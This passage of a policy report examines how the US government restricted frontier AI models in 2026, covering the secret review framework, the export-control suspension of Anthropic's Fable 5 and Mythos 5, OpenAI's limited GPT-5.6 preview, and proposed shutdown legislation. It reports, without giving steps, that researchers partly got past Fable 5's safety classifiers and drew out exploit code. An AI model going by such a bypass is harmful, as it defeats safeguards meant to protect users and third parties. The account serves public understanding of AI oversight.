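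The senators argued that secrecy could damage the American industry that the order was meant to help. If customers cannot predict whether the government will suspend or limit an American model, they may build their systems on Chinese ones, which are often cheap and easy to obtain. The letter does not show that many customers have done this. But even a supporter of light regulation could accept the argument, because it does not depend on distrust of the administration. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported on 9 September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked Trump to release the document.

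Protect Democracy, an American group that campaigns against authoritarian government, filed requests on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that gives the public access to federal records. It asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's export-control bureau for the framework, the names of the participants, the terms of participation and the legal authority. It sued all four on 1 September. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) argued that the value of the records was "measured in weeks" because new frontier models were already going through the secret review. The group's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argued more broadly that the administration had a history of using regulation to reward and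 punish companies and should not have the public's blind trust.

The first response came quickly. By 15 September the government had released 132 pages, apparently all from the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found almost everything blacked out. He could learn little more than that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

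The second response contained no records at all, but it revealed more. On 30 October the government told Protect Democracy that it had found 30 records, 60 pages in total, and would withhold every page. As usual in such cases, it supplied an index describing each record and the legal ground for withholding it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), an article on a small news site, summarises the index:

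- a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models";
- a seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May, with discussion of legal authorities between the National Cyber Director's office and government lawyers;
- 28 emails and letters, 46 pages in total and dated from 25 June to 17 September, which told AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model.

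The framework is short. The draft order is the only record that the government identified as addressing the scheme's legal authority, so officials were apparently still discussing that authority nine days before Trump signed the order.

The government claimed that three exemptions allowed it to withhold the framework. One applies when disclosure could gravely damage national security, but it covers only classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the document later, or it may mix classified and unclassified passages. If it is mixed, the law would normally require them to release the unclassified part, but the government said that no part could reasonably be separated. Another exemption mainly protects internal advice and deliberation, which fits poorly with a finished document that officials had already taken companies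 through. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims, and as of early December no official or leaked copy of the framework is publicly known.

### Which models the government has reviewed

The 28 letters and emails are the best public evidence that officials have used the scheme. According to the index, the trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that the National Cyber Director's office received. It appears that a developer sends in a list of customers and the office replies with the names it has cleared. Protecting the lists is reasonable, because publishing them would reveal a company's business and let attackers see which organisations had the model. The office could describe how it chooses which customers to clear without revealing either.

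The earliest email was sent five weeks before the framework was complete, and one day before Commerce restored trusted partners' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to a small group. Officials were therefore clearing partners, quite possibly for one or both of those models, before they had finished writing the rules.

It is not known whether GPT-6 Astra went through the process. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, within the period the emails and letters cover, and it would be surprising if the NSA had taken no interest in a model that OpenAI itself had placed at its highest level of cyber danger. But the index names no models, and OpenAI could have declined to take part. There is even less evidence about Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A developer's statement that it had given the government early access would not show that a model went through the process, because the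 developer might mean only a test by CAISI.

According to Conner, the questions still open in mid-October included which models the framework covers, who has access to the document, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to allies. When Axios asked in August whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond.

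### The Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed, and on 4 October he announced another body, an interagency Super Intelligence Force, to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Force will work with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, and will report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days. The report is due on 1 February 2027 if the 120 days are counted from the announcement.

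The Force is to consult a much wider range of people than the developers who are the only ones known to have commented on the framework. It could recommend that the White House publish the document, or that another body take over from the NSA. But its remit, as Crowell & Moring describe it, is general and does not mention covered frontier models, and no change to the Director's role has been announced.

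## Two US interventions in June 2026: Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6

The US government first intervened against particular models while it was still writing its framework for covered frontier models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order under export-control law to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6, which it says it did at the request of officials. Critics argue that the two cases together amount to an unofficial licensing system.

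### From release to shutdown, 9 to 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block exchanges resembling hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. Anyone who got completely past Fable's safeguards would presumably have had much of Mythos's hacking ability.

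Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a partial way past them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government then learned of their report.

Officials say they first asked Anthropic to act voluntarily. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked the company to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company had refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays a similar account that an unnamed official gave Axios. Anthropic did not mention such a request in either of its public statements.

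The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which reproduces a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a licence, but did not say why the restriction was necessary.

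The order covered a French student in Chicago and some of Anthropic's own engineers as well as customers abroad, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Because it also took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, the company disabled both models for all users that evening.

Transformer argued that officials knew this would happen and wanted the models off the market for Americans too. That is an inference, but the unnamed official gave it some support by saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Such a delay would do little good if American criminals could still use the model.

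### How serious the bypass was

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the bypass as narrow, unlocking one kind of behaviour rather than a wide range. Testers had spent thousands of hours before the release looking for a universal bypass without finding one. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws as Fable 5. Every model it tested, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, quoted a security researcher who had reviewed the findings and thought Amazon's staff had asked the model only what "normal defenders" would ask.

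Sacks, by contrast, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders must rely mostly on Anthropic's tests. These are good evidence against the claim that the material in Amazon's report was dangerous in itself, but weaker evidence against the fear that someone could extend the same method, because results from weaker models cannot show how much more Fable 5 would have revealed. Anthropic's first statement left out the exploit code, which the company acknowledged on 30 June.

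There was no agreed scale for judging how serious a bypass was, so officials and Anthropic could agree on what the researchers had done and still disagree on whether it justified a shutdown. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A bypass is scored on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others can obtain the method. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first two criteria.

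On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether other public models had the same ability and whether Commerce had judged every model by the same standard. If GPT-5.5 could do the same things, as Anthropic claimed, either Fable 5 was a false positive or officials knew of a further danger they did not disclose.

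### The terms of restoration

Commerce first relaxed the order for Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), a letter from Lutnick on 26 June allowed more than 100 American companies and government agencies, listed in an annex, to use it without a licence. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. The letter did not mention Fable 5.

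This order of events makes some sense, because officials could check a list of named organisations but not the millions of people who might use Fable 5. The letter also suggests that the bypass was not the only concern. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the danger that an export reaches someone other than its approved user. Semafor had earlier reported that officials were concerned Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Better safeguards on Fable 5 would not have addressed concerns about who had access to Mythos.

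On 30 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models, according to techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

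Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine programming. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the original shutdown is harder to justify, but CAISI has not published a report that would confirm Anthropic's account.

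Anthropic also promised designated government partners earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to work with the government's testers, and computing power for joint research. It repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process written into law and applied equally to all developers.

The export controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* gives 19 days, which is right only if both the first and last days count. Users had Fable 5 for three days before losing access, then waited 19 days until Anthropic restored it on 1 July.

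### Exports and deemed exports

Commerce's export-control bureau, BIS, administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover "deemed exports" as well as goods sent abroad. A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The regulations treat it as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. Under this rule, an engineer in Texas who gives controlled turbine designs to an Indian colleague on a work visa has exported them to India.

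Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses these letters to notify a single company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. BIS had previously used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. They suit emergencies because they take effect immediately, without public consultation.

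Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But his order covered foreigners of every nationality, and he did not identify any military-intelligence use. He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act on interim controls for emerging technology. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the same section requires.

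It is harder to say what Anthropic would have been exporting. Rozenshtein considers the model's weights the clearest fit because they are the technology itself, but they stay on Anthropic's servers and customers never receive them. A control on weights alone would mainly have affected the company's foreign employees, perhaps including people it needed to fix the bypass. The earlier classification for model weights, ECCN 4E091, would not have applied to ordinary customers either.

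Customers send the model a prompt and receive an answer, without seeing its weights, design or source code. Harvard Law Review therefore calls it a considerable stretch to treat this exchange as a release of the model's technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. BIS has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can sometimes recover the source code from it.

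In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law had not traditionally covered remote access. The bill is some evidence for that, although legislators sometimes pass a bill only to remove doubt about what the law already covers.

### The best case for the government's authority

The government's most promising argument is that some of the model's answers may count as technology under the regulations, which define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items. An answer that helped someone build controlled hacking software might qualify, and the user would have received it. Just Security has warned that someone in a restricted country could try to get code for a missile guidance system from an American model without obtaining its weights. If Anthropic's safeguards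 could not reliably block such answers, stopping all foreign use would be the surest way to prevent an illegal export.

But the letter required a licence for the models rather than for particular answers, and it did not specify which controlled items the answers would help to develop. Most answers have nothing to do with controlled items. The argument could support a broad ban only if the safeguards were inadequate, and Anthropic disputed that they were.

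Commerce could also point to distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models, so it could not easily dismiss the argument. Still, distillation is a better reason to control bulk use than to stop the French student in Chicago from asking one question.

Loveless, an export lawyer, argues in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that officials who fear a leak can reasonably stop the transfer first and settle the technical merits later. This argument has some force, because an attacker who finds a flaw in three days still knows it after the developer withdraws the model. But it justifies a short suspension much better than an open-ended one issued without reasons.

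Rozenshtein thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face. The Export Control Reform Act also exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so companies have fewer grounds to challenge them than in most disputes with an agency. The company Legion Legaltech still sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Fable 5 and its answers are informational materials, which a different law protects from some government controls. No court is known to have ruled on Commerce's theory before Lutnick withdrew the order, so officials could use it again.

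### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Commerce relaxed the order on Mythos 5, OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models to a small group of customers. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities in advance, and that it was starting with a limited preview at the government's request. OpenAI expected a general release within weeks. It did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", but called it the strongest path to broader availability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, and said that OpenAI had planned an open launch.

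Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the roughly 20 companies that took part. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, relaying a report by The Information, says Altman told staff that officials would approve customers case by case. OpenAI wrote only that the customers' participation had been "shared with the government", which could mean that the company just sent officials a list. The emails about trusted partners that the government later withheld from Protect Democracy begin on 25 June, which somewhat supports the press accounts.

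The reason for the request is less clear. TechSpot attributes it to concerns in the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and says officials wanted intelligence agencies to have time to look for threats. Nobody has reported a bypass like the one at Anthropic. By OpenAI's account, its flagship model, Sol, was below the company's Critical level for hacking. Sol found flaws in two web browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. But it was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing only about a third as much text. Sol's hacking ability, rather than any particular incident, probably prompted the request.

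On 8 July, twelve days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The phrase implies that the government gave permission, but OpenAI had described a looser role in June, when it told Axios that officials supported a wider release unless further testing raised concerns. The government has not published a decision, a test result or the criteria it used.

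### Whether the two cases amount to licensing

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission to release a product. From 12 June, the order required a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to foreign users, but Anthropic had not needed permission to release the models three days earlier. OpenAI was not under any order, and Executive Order 14409 states that it does not create a mandatory licence. The claim of de facto licensing, meaning licensing in practice without a law that requires it, therefore depends on why OpenAI agreed.

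The Center for American Progress infers that OpenAI wanted to avoid the treatment Anthropic had received. The same legal theory would have applied to GPT-5.6, and an order could have shut it down worldwide within hours. The Foundation for American Innovation argued on the day of the preview that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what safety standards a company had to meet. A developer that doesn't know the rules has a strong reason to do what officials ask.

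The best support for the inference is what reportedly happened to Anthropic. If Sacks is right, officials asked the company to fix or withdraw Fable 5 and, when it refused, forced it to stop. OpenAI received its own request within two weeks and gave up its planned launch, although it disliked the process. Semafor described Lutnick's letter of 26 June as the start of a regime in which the government controls releases.

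OpenAI replies that it acted voluntarily, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company contrasted its situation with Anthropic's on this point. The timing gives this claim some support. Axios reported that OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month, so the discussions began before Commerce moved against Anthropic. OpenAI also had its own reasons for caution. It cited uncertainty about what the model could do as one reason for a phased release, and it may have wanted the government's goodwill while officials were writing the framework. The Center for American Progress concedes that OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

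OpenAI's agreement alone doesn't show whether it acted out of fear or willingness, since it would have agreed in either case. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan controls similar to Anthropic's for other models with comparable hacking ability. If OpenAI believed those reports, it had less to fear. But if the reports were accurate, the government was treating similar models differently, which is what most worries critics of unwritten licensing.

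"De facto licensing" reasonably describes Anthropic's position after 30 June, because its commitments extend to future models and Commerce can bring back the licence requirement. For OpenAI, "a request backed by a credible threat" is probably the strongest description the public evidence supports. Both cases carry a similar practical danger. The Center for American Progress imagines officials secretly approving one political party as a trusted partner before an election and refusing the other. There is no evidence that this has happened, but no published criteria would prevent it.

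### The label on the company

The Pentagon had been in a separate dispute with Anthropic since the winter. Anthropic would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon demanded that the company permit every lawful use. In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. It ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department.

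That label concerns a supplier's conduct, not what a particular model can do, so it covers Anthropic's weakest model as well as its strongest. If Anthropic dropped its restrictions, the Pentagon's stated reason for the label would disappear, but Mythos 5 would be just as good at hacking. The new classifier satisfied Commerce on Fable 5 but left the Pentagon's label in place. The Pentagon objected to limits on Claude, while Commerce wanted stronger ones. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, made the same distinction in May, when he called Mythos "a separate national security moment" because of its hacking ability, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays his interviews with CNBC.

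Officials sometimes linked the two matters. Rozenshtein recorded that Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, celebrated the June export controls as proof that he had been right to remove Anthropic. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the order raised questions about whether the feud had played a part, and that the administration's allies denied that it had. Hegseth's remark shows hostility in the Pentagon, but it is only indirect evidence about why Commerce acted.

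Courts have so far disagreed about the label. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that this law requires a risk of sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and that a company enforcing limits in its contract did not fit that description. Lin also found that the Pentagon had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because it wanted to make a public example of Anthropic.

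On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority decided that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training restrictions into it, and that the company's motives did not matter. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling covers the Pentagon's work and does not bar Anthropic from working with the rest of the government.

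Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to reconsider. It argued that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The objection is serious because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. On 18 November the government urged the court to reject the petition, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) judged a rehearing likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, because the court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. At that point the petition was still pending and the Pentagon's label remained in force.

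## Proposals to put identification and restriction into statute

The June 2026 interventions did not settle whether the Commerce Department had the power to force a model off the market. Members of Congress, AI companies and advocacy groups have proposed laws that would specify who may restrict a model and on what grounds. None of the federal proposals was known to have passed by early December 2026. California, New York and Illinois already have laws, but these leave developers to work out whether the rules apply to them.

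### What Congress can supply

A statute can compel a company to give officials access to its model, which an executive order cannot do on its own. A statute can also define the dangerous category in public. It can set deadlines for officials, require written reasons and let a developer appeal to a court, none of which Executive Order 14409 does for a developer whose model is designated. Orders are also easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's reporting duty on his first day in office, whereas repealing a statute would have needed a vote in both houses of Congress.

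*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines the legal risks of requiring government approval before a model's release. Mark and Scher both work for organisations concerned with AI risk and favour restricting dangerous models, but they concluded that agencies would need new legislation first. One reason is the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear authorisation from Congress before an agency claims a power of vast economic or political significance. The power to impose a general licensing requirement on advanced AI models would probably fall under this doctrine.

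Mark and Scher also warned that agencies may make rules too slowly for AI. Under the leading federal bill, for example, a change to the compute threshold could not take effect until 180 days after publication. The length of the hacking tasks that models can complete would more than double in that time, according to UK AISI's February estimate.

### Prior restraint

A law that makes developers wait for permission may also be a prior restraint, which stops speech before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, but whether releasing a model counts as speech is unsettled. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment likely protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on the Bernstein case of the 1990s, in which a developer challenged the requirement to get an export licence for his encryption program. A district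 court treated the software as speech. The appeals court, on their reading, did not extend this to object code, which instructs a machine rather than a person. Weights resemble object code in that respect, but the case is not binding precedent.

Even if the First Amendment protects models, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing scheme with adequate procedural safeguards. The Supreme Court set out the usual safeguards in a film censorship case, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). The censor had to go to court to keep a film off the screen, any ban before the court's decision had to be brief, and the court had to decide promptly. Later cases relaxed these rules for licences that do not depend on content, but a licensing decision based on what a model might explain about a virus arguably does depend on content.

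Secrecy orders for AI research would be much harder to defend. The Atomic Energy Act is a precedent for classifying privately produced science, but Mark and Scher think courts would presume such orders unconstitutional unless the government showed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That presumption would protect a researcher who wanted to publish a training method, but it would not help outsiders obtain the NSA's classified benchmark, because the government may keep its own tests secret without restricting anyone's speech.

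### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the leading federal bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists two more sponsors from each party.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A model above that threshold qualifies without an official designating it. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the threshold but not lower it. A model like DeepSeek's R1, which was trained with about a thirtieth of that compute, would therefore fall outside both the category and the bill's emergency powers, even if tests showed it was the best hacking model in the world.

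Duties increase with the developer's size, measured over the previous three years:

- every developer of a frontier model publishes a report on its risk assessments when it releases a model;
- a developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending also publishes a safety framework and pays for an annual outside audit;
- a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending must also open its records and systems to a licensed private assessor, who reports at least every six months.

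Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An assessor who found such a risk would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. But the bill gives the government's own testers no right to examine the model. For smaller developers, which need no licensed assessor, the Secretary would depend largely on the developers' own reports and on whatever CAISI could obtain voluntarily.

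An emergency order would start as a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. Before issuing it, the Secretary must offer the developer a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent to wait. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing. At the hearing, the developer can see the information behind the order, and the Secretary bears the burden of proof. The Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The provisional order lapses after 45 days unless a final order replaces it.

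A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary needs a new finding to renew it. The developer can challenge it in the federal district court in Washington, which may set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful. Violating either kind of order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean up to ten years in prison.

This is a great improvement on a confidential letter without reasons, but courts cannot review a provisional order until a final one exists, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. The Secretary also does not have to publish a provisional order, although Congress gets a copy within three days. Commerce could therefore shut down a model for 45 days, longer than the 18 days Anthropic's models were under export controls, and let the order lapse without defending it in court.

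The bill also would not have clearly settled the main factual dispute about Fable 5, in which Anthropic argued that weaker public models could find the same flaws. For help with a weapon, the bill counts only assistance that is "not publicly available", which seems to favour Anthropic. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from somewhere other than a foundation model, so officials could argue that a rival chatbot's answers do not count as public.

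Another clause makes these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This would be a serious constraint, because courts usually give a president the least latitude when he acts against a statute. Officials might avoid it by citing a different reason, such as the diversion of exports to China. The clause covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model, which might include informal pressure. But its remedy is to make the action unenforceable, which does little for a company that has agreed to a request.

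Trahan was rewriting the bill in November, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The new version would override only less strict state laws, expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. The report mentioned no change to the emergency orders.

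### The June draft and the AI Kill Switch Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a 269-page discussion draft that the same two members released on 4 June. The draft applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and had more than $500 million in annual revenue. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among them. The draft applied to any company that met these criteria, without an official having to decide that a particular model was dangerous.

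Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reported that the draft would have required these companies to publish their safety plans and, before each release, the risks they had assessed and the results. Licensed auditors would have checked the companies every six months, and violations could have cost $1 million a day. CAISI would have overseen the scheme with $300 million over three years. The July bill requires six-monthly assessments only of much larger developers. A company earning $1 billion a year would have needed them under the draft but does not need them under the bill.

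The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, is narrower. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, the bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from a model, and defying an emergency shutdown order could cost them up to $20 million a day.

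Accounts differ on what would trigger the power. Tom's Hardware described a power to act when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office, described a power over systems that could cause such harm. The department would use it in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. The second version would let officials act before anybody was hurt, but they would be relying on a prediction that a developer could dispute.

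The two bills also overlap on who could order a shutdown. If Congress passed both as introduced, one would let Homeland Security do so, while the FRONTIER Act would reserve that power to Commerce, with an exception only for laws that expressly refer to the Act's emergency section.

In November Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released the outline of another proposal, Lau and colleagues noted. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a plan in September to ban "superintelligence" outright. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) says the ban would include systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. Applying that definition would require a test, because current models exceed people at some tasks and fail at others.

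### How soon a judge would be involved

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), gives a more detailed design for emergency orders. Its rules would cover a developer that has trained or begun training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The regulator would review the compute threshold regularly and eventually work with CAISI to replace it with a definition based on what models can do.

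Government examiners would test models against minimum safety standards from the start. The standards would cover five dangers: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. Each developer would state in its framework the conditions under which it must stop development or release, so it would know many of the grounds for a halt in advance. The regulator would publish the frameworks. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

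If a model posed a danger that the standards had not anticipated, senior officials named in the law could halt it immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The order would stay in force while the court considered the case, but only for a fixed period.

Anthropic's draft bill, which it shared privately with members of Congress, would require the government to go to court before halting a model. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that only Commerce could ask for a halt, and that it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. The danger must be foreseeable and near-term, meet the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 50 people or $1 billion, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Anthropic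 has an obvious interest in making the power hard to use, because it was shut down in June.

The table applies the three designs to the Fable 5 order of Friday 12 June, assuming that the model was covered and that officials claimed a sufficient danger.

| Design | Who could halt the model | What would have happened to Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Halted at once, for up to 45 days (27 July) without ordinary court review |
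| ARI | Senior officials named in the law | Halted at once, but released on Monday 15 June unless the government had gone to court |
| Anthropic's draft | A judge, at Commerce's request | Still available until the judge ruled |

ARI's design seems the best compromise. It lets officials stop an attack that is hours away and makes the government justify itself in court within days, much as *Freedman* requires. Anthropic's version gives developers more protection, but a model could do a lot of damage while a judge read technical evidence for the first time.

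### State laws in which developers classify themselves

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, uses the same 10^26 threshold for frontier models, and its heavier duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous level. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has similar thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. California generally gives developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and New York gives them 72 hours.

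No state official has to designate a model under these laws. The developer calculates its own compute and revenue, sets its own danger levels and tests its own models against them. This requires little of the state, but a developer that misjudges a model, or sets its danger level too high, may release a dangerous model while fully complying with the law. The state can much more easily punish a developer for breaking its own framework than for writing a weak one.

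Illinois' SB 315 adds a requirement that large developers undergo independent audits. An auditor can find out whether a company ran the tests it promised, which outsiders cannot see, but the protection is limited if the auditor checks the company only against its own rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) makes this criticism of a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June and based on the three state laws. The framework's audit would not check whether a developer's public report was complete or too heavily redacted. OpenAI also proposed a mandatory CAISI test before release, but CAISI could not block the model, and the developer could release it if the test was late.

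As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from enforcing their own rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. In June, Khan had warned that OpenAI's proposal might lead Congress to switch off working state laws before the federal replacement was ready. The FRONTIER Act has the same problem, because its ban on state rules would take effect immediately, while large developers would have at least a year to publish their federal frameworks and Commerce would have 180 days to set up incident reporting. California might argue that its law survives because the ban covers only "new substantive obligations". But Trahan's office told Saxena that the bill would federalise the three states' frontier safety laws (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

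### The case against a statutory choke point

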